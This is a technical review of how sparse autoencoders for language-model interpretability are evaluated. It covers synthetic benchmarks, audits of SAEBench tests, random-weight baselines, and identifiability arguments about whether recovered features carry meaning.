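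A neuron that adds a fixed vector times its activation fits the formula behind the synthetic data rather well. The neuron results differ from the benchmark in sparsity. Tigges and colleagues had to keep 320 neurons per layer on each token, while SynthSAEBench-16k has 34 active features in all. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Several neurons may well contribute to one feature, so these numbers aren't estimates of L0, but they do make an L0 of 34 look low for a large model.

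Sparse autoencoders also face a practical challenge, regardless of what is true about superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without any labels steered a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. If neurons are good enough for such tasks, it matters less which autoencoder recovers planted features best.

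### Testing the linear picture directly

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, defend the idea of a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M directions and no small set of directions comes close to cancelling out. They prove that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can reproduce every vector with fewer than K active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some inputs.

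The requirement of varied combinations rules out hierarchy, where a child never fires without its parent. The absorbed code for "dog" and "golden retriever" reproduces every vector with fewer active features than the true code, so uniqueness fails in the case where autoencoders have the most trouble. Peng and colleagues treat hierarchy in a separate theorem, which guarantees that latents fire at the right times but not that their directions are right.

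Real autoencoders are smaller than M and only approximate. For these, the researchers prove a "recovery principle". A dictionary with m latents and a near-optimal loss recovers every feature whose firing probability satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C · (sum of the firing probabilities of all features after the m most common)

where C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. In SynthSAEBench-16k with 4,096 latents, that sum is about 9, and even the most common feature has a probability of only 0.4, so the theorem would promise nothing unless C were below 0.05. In the researchers' own simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

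The principle is still useful because it leads to predictions that contradicted the common belief that latents are unstable and keep splitting into narrower ones as autoencoders grow. The researchers tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors for search, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents.

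They first predicted that many latents in a small autoencoder would reappear in every larger one. In autoencoders with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes. They also predicted that autoencoders trained on different texts would share latents. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

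These matches can't be chance, since the best of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given latent. But the threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, was lenient. A latent in the small autoencoder that mixed two perpendicular features equally would still match a latent in the large one that represented only one of them. Stable latents could also be wrong, because all the autoencoders have similar losses and may learn the same mixtures.

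The third prediction is more specific. A general feature that splits up as the autoencoder grows should return once there are enough latents for both parent and children. In the Gemini model, the researchers followed the latent for words beginning with "a" and measured its recall on four groups of such words:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
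| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

As predicted, the general latent splits and then recovers as the autoencoders get larger. The synthetic examples show the same sequence, with hedging when there is one latent, absorption when there are two, and both latents able to be correct when there is one for every feature. However, the larger autoencoders also had a higher L0 (128, compared with 32 for the smaller ones), and the splitting disappeared when the smaller ones were given an L0 of 128 too. Too strict a limit on L0 therefore seems to have caused most of the splitting. This agrees with the synthetic experiments on L0 but is weaker support for the prediction about width.

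Peng and colleagues' results make the linear picture more credible for these two models. But both models produce one vector for a whole text, while most autoencoders in this field are trained on the residual stream of a model that predicts the next token. The researchers call the residual stream the natural place to repeat the tests.

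## Are the tests used on real language models more trustworthy?

BeFOND's success on Gemma-2-2B is evidence for synthetic data only if SAEBench scores good autoencoders higher than bad ones. To check this, Chanin rebuilt three of the SAEBench tests on synthetic data, where the correct ranking is known. Other teams ran such tests on partly random autoencoders, or on language models with random weights, to see whether the scores would drop. Most of the tests were less reliable than researchers had assumed. Probing did best in the synthetic audit, but even random latents achieve a large part of a normal probing score.

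### Three tests rebuilt on SynthSAEBench-16k

The three tests work as follows:

- Sparse probing works like the single-feature probing described earlier, except that the classifier may use the k latents that best separate the labelled examples. In the synthetic version, the classifier has to detect when a planted feature fires. Some of the 92 tasks combine two or three features, because a model might store "the letter L" as one feature for the capital and another for the lower case.
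- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures how well latents keep similar concepts apart. On language models, it trains a probe for each of four professions, then switches off the N latents whose removal most damages one of the probes. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the other three. If the first probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 5 each, the score is 0.15. The synthetic version uses 60 groups of four sibling features.
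- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. If all the doctors in the training data are men and everyone else is a woman, a probe for "doctor" can rely on gender. The program switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. The synthetic version uses 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees.

Synthetic data can't be used to check automated descriptions or RAVEL. The planted features have no text for a language model to describe, and RAVEL needs a real model whose answers can change.

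Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, using five architectures at seven L0 values. He added three degraded versions of one JumpReLU autoencoder and a "perfect oracle" that has the 4,096 most common planted directions and always outputs their true strengths. He compared each test's ranking of the trained autoencoders with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Features outside the 4,096 most common serve as a negative control, since the autoencoders are not expected to have latents for them.

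| Test | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing, single features outside the first 4,096 (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the first 4,096 (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

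Probing scores track MCC fairly well. With 35 autoencoders, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation of about 0.17 in either direction, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. The correlation drops to 0.49 for single features because the task becomes too easy. With 16 latents to choose from, almost every trained autoencoder scores above 99%, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing is therefore more useful for identifying poor autoencoders than for ranking good ones.

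Probing scores also predict F1 less well than they predict MCC. For single features at k = 16, their correlation with F1 was −0.22. The classifier sets its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often on weak evidence doesn't lower the score. A high probing score therefore doesn't show that a latent works as a detector on its own.

TPP did much worse. At its usual setting of N = 10, it was unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69, so the autoencoders with the most accurate latents tended to get the lowest TPP scores. At every setting, it correlated better with MCC on the control features than on the features the autoencoders were supposed to learn.

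SCR looks reasonable when it switches off N = 10 latents, but the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. At larger N, better autoencoders got worse scores. This is probably because N is fixed. In the oracle, a single latent carries all the information about a feature, so switching off nine more, or 499 more, only removes other features, possibly including the one the probe relies on. An autoencoder that spreads the feature over many latents is affected less.

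Chanin also repeated the audit on three variants of the synthetic data, with different firing rates or more variable strengths. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which he considers too wide to be chance. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and even unrelated rankings of five items often have correlations of 0.5 or more. The oracle's low score is better evidence against SCR.

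A test could fail on SynthSAEBench-16k and still work on a language model, but some of the checks on Gemma-2-2B don't depend on synthetic data, and they also count against TPP and SCR.

### How noisy are the scores on Gemma-2-2B?

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders that a test could reliably detect if run once on each. This is 3.93 times the standard deviation, which allows for noise in both scores and for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs.

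| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, original 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The larger probing suite is much more precise than the original. BeFOND leads on that suite and on RAVEL by well over the smallest reliable difference, so test noise can't explain either lead.

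Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, with three seeds for each variant. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the larger probing suite, and RAVEL. On several others, including TPP and SCR at some settings, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Many papers propose improvements of about this size and support them with a single training run.

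The tests also ranked the autoencoders differently. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.44 when the autoencoders were very different, and only 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants.

### Do scores improve with more training?

A useful test should usually give a higher score to an autoencoder trained for longer. Chanin saved four autoencoders at 28 points during 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. Scores for probing, RAVEL and automated descriptions improved during training. TPP scores fell for all four autoencoders whenever N was 50 or more, and SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at N = 10.

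He treats these declines as a clear sign that the tests are faulty. The declines alone are weaker evidence, because training can make features worse, as it did in *Sparse but Wrong* when L0 was too low. But TPP and SCR also failed on synthetic data, where MCC measures quality independently, so the tests are probably at fault.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with 25 or 50 million tokens was close to that with 500 million. Probing results hardly changed with the amount of data, and automated descriptions sometimes scored higher with less data.

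The latents themselves changed a lot. Ghosh and colleagues compared each latent with those in the autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a match as strict if the encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2% of latents at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. So two autoencoders can have similar benchmark scores but mostly different latents.

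These percentages measure agreement with another autoencoder, which may itself be wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from starting both training runs with the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

### Breaking an autoencoder on purpose

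Another way to check a test is to damage an autoencoder and see whether its score falls. Chanin did this with a Gemma Scope autoencoder that has about 16,000 latents. In one version, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and set the threshold to keep L0 the same.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
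| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger suite, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the scores for probing or automated descriptions, because both depend only on when latents fire. A dictionary could be completely wrong without affecting either score. RAVEL and SCR scores fell sharply, so they depend on the decoder. TPP fell too, but its original score had a standard deviation of 0.029, which makes the fall hard to distinguish from noise.

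Random weights lowered every score, but the scores for probing and automated descriptions stayed well above 0.5, which is chance level. The random latents still receive activations from a trained language model, and those activations contain much information about the text. Among 16,000 random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept. Random latents are therefore a better baseline for these tests than 0.5.

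### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of the weights at or near random values. They used three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random and the encoder trains as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. If a training step takes it too far, the program moves it back.

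If the tests detect real features, Korznikov and colleagues argue, full training should beat these baselines easily. They report that the baselines nearly match it instead, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which they measure with RAVEL. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

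| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close on every test. The frozen decoder does well on probing, which is not very surprising because probing doesn't use the decoder and the encoder was still trained. The decoder's "random" directions also contain some information about the model in this version, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

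The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for tests that depend only on when latents fire. Its probing accuracy with one latent is 0.64, about 60% of the way from chance to the fully trained score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated descriptions. Random firing patterns therefore do surprisingly well, but not as well as trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between full training and a baseline, covering two architectures and three layers from two language models. Full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. With three seeds per version, these tests could easily miss a small difference.

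We can learn very little from some of the RAVEL comparisons. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave the other attributes unchanged. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.51 and its baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for full training. RAVEL can separate good autoencoders from bad ones only where the good ones can make successful edits.

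### What can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The most striking result is that the soft-frozen decoder matches full training on RAVEL at layer 12. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given feature direction. They conclude that the autoencoder must be combining nearly random directions rather than finding features.

However, the calculation only rules out a cosine of 0.8 or more between the feature and a latent's starting direction, which the latent would need in order to match the feature exactly. A latent can still learn a good part of a feature. Suppose its random starting direction is w and a feature d is perpendicular to it. The latent may move to

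0.8·w + 0.6·d

which has a length of one and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with w. Its cosine with the feature is now 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.10. So every latent can learn a substantial component of some feature, while the encoder is free to learn when that feature is present.

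At a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent can still learn a component of 0.31, and that autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.69 and a RAVEL score of 0.68. With the same kind of random directions fully frozen, the figures were 0.43 and 0.56. Letting the decoder learn even a little therefore closes much of the gap between frozen and full training. The soft-frozen result is evidence that a good RAVEL score doesn't require accurate directions, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough.

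Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because ordinary training seemed to move the decoder very little at first. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. If this is typical, researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off may stop before the directions are right. Ghosh and colleagues' results also suggest this, since strict matches kept increasing after reconstruction had nearly stopped improving.

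### Language models with random weights

The frozen baselines randomize the autoencoder and keep the trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others were the original models before any training.

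To score a description, the researchers marked words in a text and asked a language model whether the latent fired on those words. The scores for trained and random models overlapped on Pythia-6.9B and were further apart on the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell to about chance.

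A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which words it reads. If a vector is a sum of features, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …) = c₁(Wd₁) + c₂(Wd₂) + …

The strengths are unchanged and each feature has a new direction, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, data with this structure seemed to keep it after passing through a small random network. Random networks also made pure noise easier to reconstruct from a few latents, so they may create some sparse structure too. The researchers don't know which effect matters more.

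Latents that fire on a single word are very easy to describe, and they were common in the random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it was lower and didn't increase with depth, a difference that the description scores had not shown.

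The autoencoders' results on the random models may well have been correct. A latent for the word "file" can correspond to a real direction in a random transformer's activations, and it might score perfectly against ground truth if any existed. So a good description of a latent isn't evidence that the model learned something. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

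### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with results like those of Heap and colleagues. Its own example uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual statistical correction would remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

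Probing scores on random latents seem to be a case of this harder kind. SAEBench measures accuracy on held-out text, so the classifier is using real information, not a statistical accident as in the salmon result. The mistake is to credit the autoencoder for that information.

As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized versions of the network and counting how often they score as well as the real one. Twenty versions are enough for a conventional significance test, because if the real network beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers don't need to retrain anything, since they can randomize a single layer, rotate the activations at random, or shuffle the labels. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

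However, a comparison with random networks can't show which of two explanations is correct if both beat the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and describes it as the deeper problem. In absorption, for example, the correct code for "dog" and "golden retriever" and the absorbed code both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and both would easily beat random latents. On synthetic data, researchers can use MCC and F1 to distinguish them.

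## Do the scores measure decomposition or an understanding of meaning?

MCC and F1 can distinguish the correct code for "dog" and "golden retriever" from the absorbed one because the experimenter has an answer key, which lists the directions and records which ones were active on each sample. The key has no labels such as "dog", so the scores measure only decomposition, that is, how well an autoencoder splits a mixed signal into the parts that went into it. It is less obvious whether a good decomposition also reveals anything about what the parts mean.

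### Statistical and semantic structure

The statistical structure of a set of features is how often and how strongly they fire, which ones fire together, and how their directions are arranged. Their semantic structure is what they are about, what they do in a model's computation, and how a person would correctly describe them.

The three parts of semantic structure can differ from one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Suppose such a model has a feature that tracks fingers in the input and serves as evidence of fish in the computation, making the answer "fish" more likely. "Fish" would be a poor description of the feature, even though it fits most of the training photographs, because the feature would also fire on a hand holding a cup. The "John" neuron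 that Shone and Dunlap found is the opposite case, since it responds to two unrelated topics but has a single effect on the output.

### Renaming the planted features

The scores below are hypothetical results for an autoencoder on three features from one tree of a synthetic dataset. We can call the features "animal", "dog" and "poodle", or "tax", "levy" and "tariff".

| Feature | Parent | Firing rate | Cosine with matched latent | F1 | First naming | Second naming |
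|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 | Animal | Tax |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.88 | 0.90 | Dog | Levy |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.55 | Poodle | Tariff |

The choice of names can't affect any of the numbers, for the following reasons:

1. The generator uses a direction, a firing threshold, a mean strength, a spread, some correlation weights and a place in a tree for each feature. It does not use a name.
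2. It computes every activation vector from these numbers and some random draws. With the same random seed, both namings give exactly the same vectors.
3. The autoencoder trains on the vectors alone. If it starts from the same weights, it ends up with the same latents.
4. MCC, F1, uniqueness, L0 and explained variance depend only on the vectors, the directions and the firings, so all of them stay the same.

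No score can therefore be evidence that an autoencoder has found "poodle" rather than "tariff".

This argument alone proves less than it seems to, because we could also rename the latents of an autoencoder trained on a language model without changing its reconstruction error or its L0. If we gave the name "tariff" to a latent that fires on passages about poodles, the latent would still be about poodles and the name would be wrong.

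The argument needs a second premise, that nothing in the generator could make a feature's name wrong. A good name for a feature in a language model has to fit the text that comes before the activation vector, the prediction that comes after it, or both. The generator makes its vectors from random numbers and computes nothing from them. Feature 3 tracks whether one of those numbers passed a threshold while its parent was active, so the only correct description of it would be something like "the child of feature 2 that fires on 1% of samples".

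Chanin defines an autoencoder's quality as how well its latent directions align with "semantically meaningful features". On synthetic data, however, he measures alignment with planted directions, which covers only part of that definition.

### Meaning leaves traces in the data

One could reply that the planted structure isn't arbitrary. A poodle is a dog because of what the words mean, so a "poodle" feature should fire only when the "dog" feature does. Meaning produces hierarchy, exclusion and co-occurrence in data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built all three into their generator.

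The reply is right about how autoencoders behave. An autoencoder trained on a language model also receives only vectors, so only their statistical structure can affect what it learns. From this point of view, the renaming argument describes an advantage of synthetic data, since a result about parent and child features should hold whatever those features represent. Absorption, for example, appeared in both toy data and Gemma-2-2B.

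But the same traces can come from different contents. Suppose we had a real classification of animals with the same shape as one tree in SynthSAEBench-16k, and wanted to assign its 85 names to the tree's 85 planted features. The tree has 21 features with four children each, and we can order each group of four in 24 ways, so there are 24²¹, or about 10²⁹, assignments that put every name under the right parent. Firing rates would hardly narrow this down, because siblings in the benchmark have almost the same rate. Names from a classification of taxes would fit equally well if it had the same shape.

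A richer pattern of relations might allow fewer readings. If someone swapped "poodle" and "tariff" throughout a large library, a reader would soon notice, because "tariff" would appear in descriptions of dogs and "poodle" in discussions of trade. Even if every word were in code, the statistics of the text might be enough to break it, because the relations between words are so irregular that few readings fit. Something similar could be true of a language model's features. It isn't true of the planted features, which have perfectly regular trees, random correlations and no correct reading to find.

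Correlations between features also have causes other than meaning. Fingers and fish appear together because of how people take photographs, and "doctor" and "man" can appear together because of a biased dataset. An autoencoder processes these like any other correlations, and hedging will mix the features in the same way. Even an autoencoder that handled co-occurrence perfectly would not show whether a given co-occurrence comes from meaning or from an accident of the data.

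### Are a model's basic directions human concepts?

Another reply is that planted features are meaningless but a language model's features are not, so an autoencoder that reliably finds the true directions will find meaningful ones in a language model. On this view, the synthetic test only needs to establish that the method is reliable.

For this to work, the model's basic directions have to match human concepts. Chanin assumes that many do but some don't. For example, if a model stores capital and lowercase L as separate features, neither one matches the concept of the letter L.

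Suppose the two features in this example have perpendicular directions, equal strengths and equal firing rates, and never fire together. A perfect autoencoder has one latent for each. As a detector of the letter L, either latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A worse autoencoder might merge the two features into one latent, whose direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. This autoencoder would have a lower MCC, but its merged latent would detect the letter L perfectly. A test that uses human labels and allows only one latent would therefore give it a higher score, even though it got the model's features wrong.

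Other concepts may be further from anything a person would think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards. The transformer's parts were meaningful in the sense that they had a clear role in the computation, but no list of concepts drawn up in advance would have contained them.

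So recovering a model's true features would give us the model's concepts, and we might then have to learn what they are. That would still be very valuable, and it is one of the review's main reasons for taking networks apart instead of searching them for concepts people already have. But a recovery score on planted directions provides no evidence about how many of a model's directions have a short description in English.

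### Interpretation as a later step

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are correct. An autoencoder does only the first. A person or another language model does the other two, using the text and the network's behaviour. It may therefore be a mistake to judge an autoencoder by whether it understands "poodle".

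I think this is the best defence of the synthetic scores, and it is mostly right. They measure the step that the autoencoder performs, without adding errors from whoever writes the descriptions. When a latent gets a bad description on a language model, either the latent or the description may be at fault, but on synthetic data the fault can only be in the latent.

The steps depend on one another, though. If absorption has removed golden retrievers from the "dog" latent, the obvious description, "dogs", is wrong, and the correct one is the odd "dogs except golden retrievers". According to the review, when a description fails its test, researchers may need a better description or a better decomposition. So on a language model, researchers judge the decomposition partly by the later steps.

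A correct decomposition doesn't guarantee a good description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses "descriptive collision", where a feature's description also fits unrelated features. It also distinguishes descriptions of what makes a feature fire from descriptions of what the feature contributes to the output. A person could get one right and the other wrong.

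A deeper problem is that dividing the work this way assumes the data contain one correct decomposition, which an autoencoder could find without using information about meaning.

### Data alone do not fix the true factors

Researchers studying disentanglement faced this difficulty before sparse autoencoders became popular. A disentangled representation has a separate entry for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's size or brightness in a picture, so changing one factor should change only one entry. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without making assumptions about the factors.

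Suppose size s and brightness t are independent, and that both follow a standard bell curve. Now define two other factors:

u = (s + t)/√2

v = (s − t)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves. Every picture has a value of u and v, and we can calculate s and t from them. A program that picked u and v at random and then made the picture would produce the same collection of pictures as one that started from size and brightness. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them. If a method finds s and t, it is right about one program and wrong about the other, because changing u alone changes both size and brightness.

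The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all together without changing their joint distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasizes that more data can't help, since even an infinite number of pictures wouldn't distinguish the two programs.

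Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify good models without the true labels. Researchers face the same problem with autoencoders for language models.

### Why sparse features can be an exception

The theorem doesn't rule out success on SynthSAEBench, because it doesn't cover the planted features. Each is exactly zero on most samples, so it has no probability density. Sparsity also breaks the symmetry between the two descriptions. If two perpendicular features fire independently, each on 10% of samples and always at strength 1, the true directions need an average of 0.2 active latents per sample. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, as in the example with u and v, a sample with one active feature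 needs two latents, even if we allow negative strengths. A sample with both features active needs only one, but such samples are rare, so the average rises to 0.37. A preference for few active latents therefore selects the true directions.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses the spark of a dictionary to give an exact condition for a sparse decomposition to be unique. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If at most m active features produce a vector and the spark is greater than 2m, no other set of strengths with at most m active features can produce the same vector.

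In the example with three directions around a circle, any two directions are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. That guarantees a unique answer only if one feature is active at a time. With two active, we had to rule out negative strengths to get a unique answer. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, which guarantees a unique answer with up to 384 active features. SynthSAEBench-16k has 34 active features on average, so its true strengths are unique given the planted directions.

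An autoencoder doesn't have them, and real activations may also contain noise. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that recovering strengths from noisy data requires stronger conditions, such as little overlap between any two directions. It adds that researchers know little about whether learned dictionaries meet such conditions.

Some features can't be told apart from the data alone, even without noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths are fixed, they add the same vector every time, so one latent is enough. If their strengths vary, every sample needs two latents, but the planted pair of directions gives no lower L0 than a pair slightly further apart. MCC would still count the second pair as less accurate,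 because it compares latents with the planted directions, which the experimenter knows but the data don't determine.

So the results depend heavily on the assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that the main one is the linear representation hypothesis. Locatello and colleagues argue that a method must prefer certain solutions, and that those solutions must be the true ones for the data. The experimenter arranges this match in synthetic data by planting the sparse, linear features that the method looks for. A high MCC therefore isn't evidence that such features are the true factors of a language model.

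### A causal definition of "semantically meaningful"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that researchers often call features "semantically meaningful" without defining the term. They suggest replacing it with criteria that an experiment can check. A feature might qualify if it is statistically independent of the others, varies between two related samples while others stay fixed, or responds to a specific intervention.

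These criteria are an improvement because a claim that something meets them can be shown to be false. But planted features can meet them too. The features outside the trees in SynthSAEBench-16k are nearly independent, and an experimenter can change the strength of any one of them without changing the others, which moves the activation vector along a single direction. A feature labelled "poodle" and one labelled "tariff" meet the criteria equally well. The criteria help establish that something is a separate variable, but not what the variable is about.

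Meaning enters when a person chooses what to vary in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which train on pairs of samples that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. If the pairs differ in sentiment, among other things, one of the recovered variables will be sentiment. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. The theorem guarantees the separation, but one of the variables corresponds to sentiment because people chose texts that differ in sentiment.

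They compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, we can discover what a feature is about only through something that responds to the difference, such as text on which it fires or a prediction it changes. Generated activations come with nothing of this kind.

### Four claims that need different evidence

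Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about autoencoders that are easy to run together. The last column of this table applies their definitions to synthetic data of the kind discussed so far:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence the survey asks for | Does a recovery score support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The method finds the target structure, where someone has specified one | Comparison with the known structure | Yes, for that structure |
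| Semantic interpretability | A description makes discriminating predictions about a feature | Tests on difficult counterexamples and similar features | No, there is nothing to describe |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | An explanation identifies computations that the original model uses | Controlled edits, plus tests of other routes through the model | No, there is no computation |
| Behavioural utility | The method succeeds at a stated task | Comparison with good alternatives, including side effects | Not directly |

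The survey stresses that the four can agree, but that nothing in their definitions guarantees it. It gives a numerical example in which an edit succeeds while the explanation behind it is wrong. A model has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. On input A they are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are all zero, so the output is 0. An experimenter takes the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copies A's component along it into B. This changes B's numbers to (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, the same as for A.

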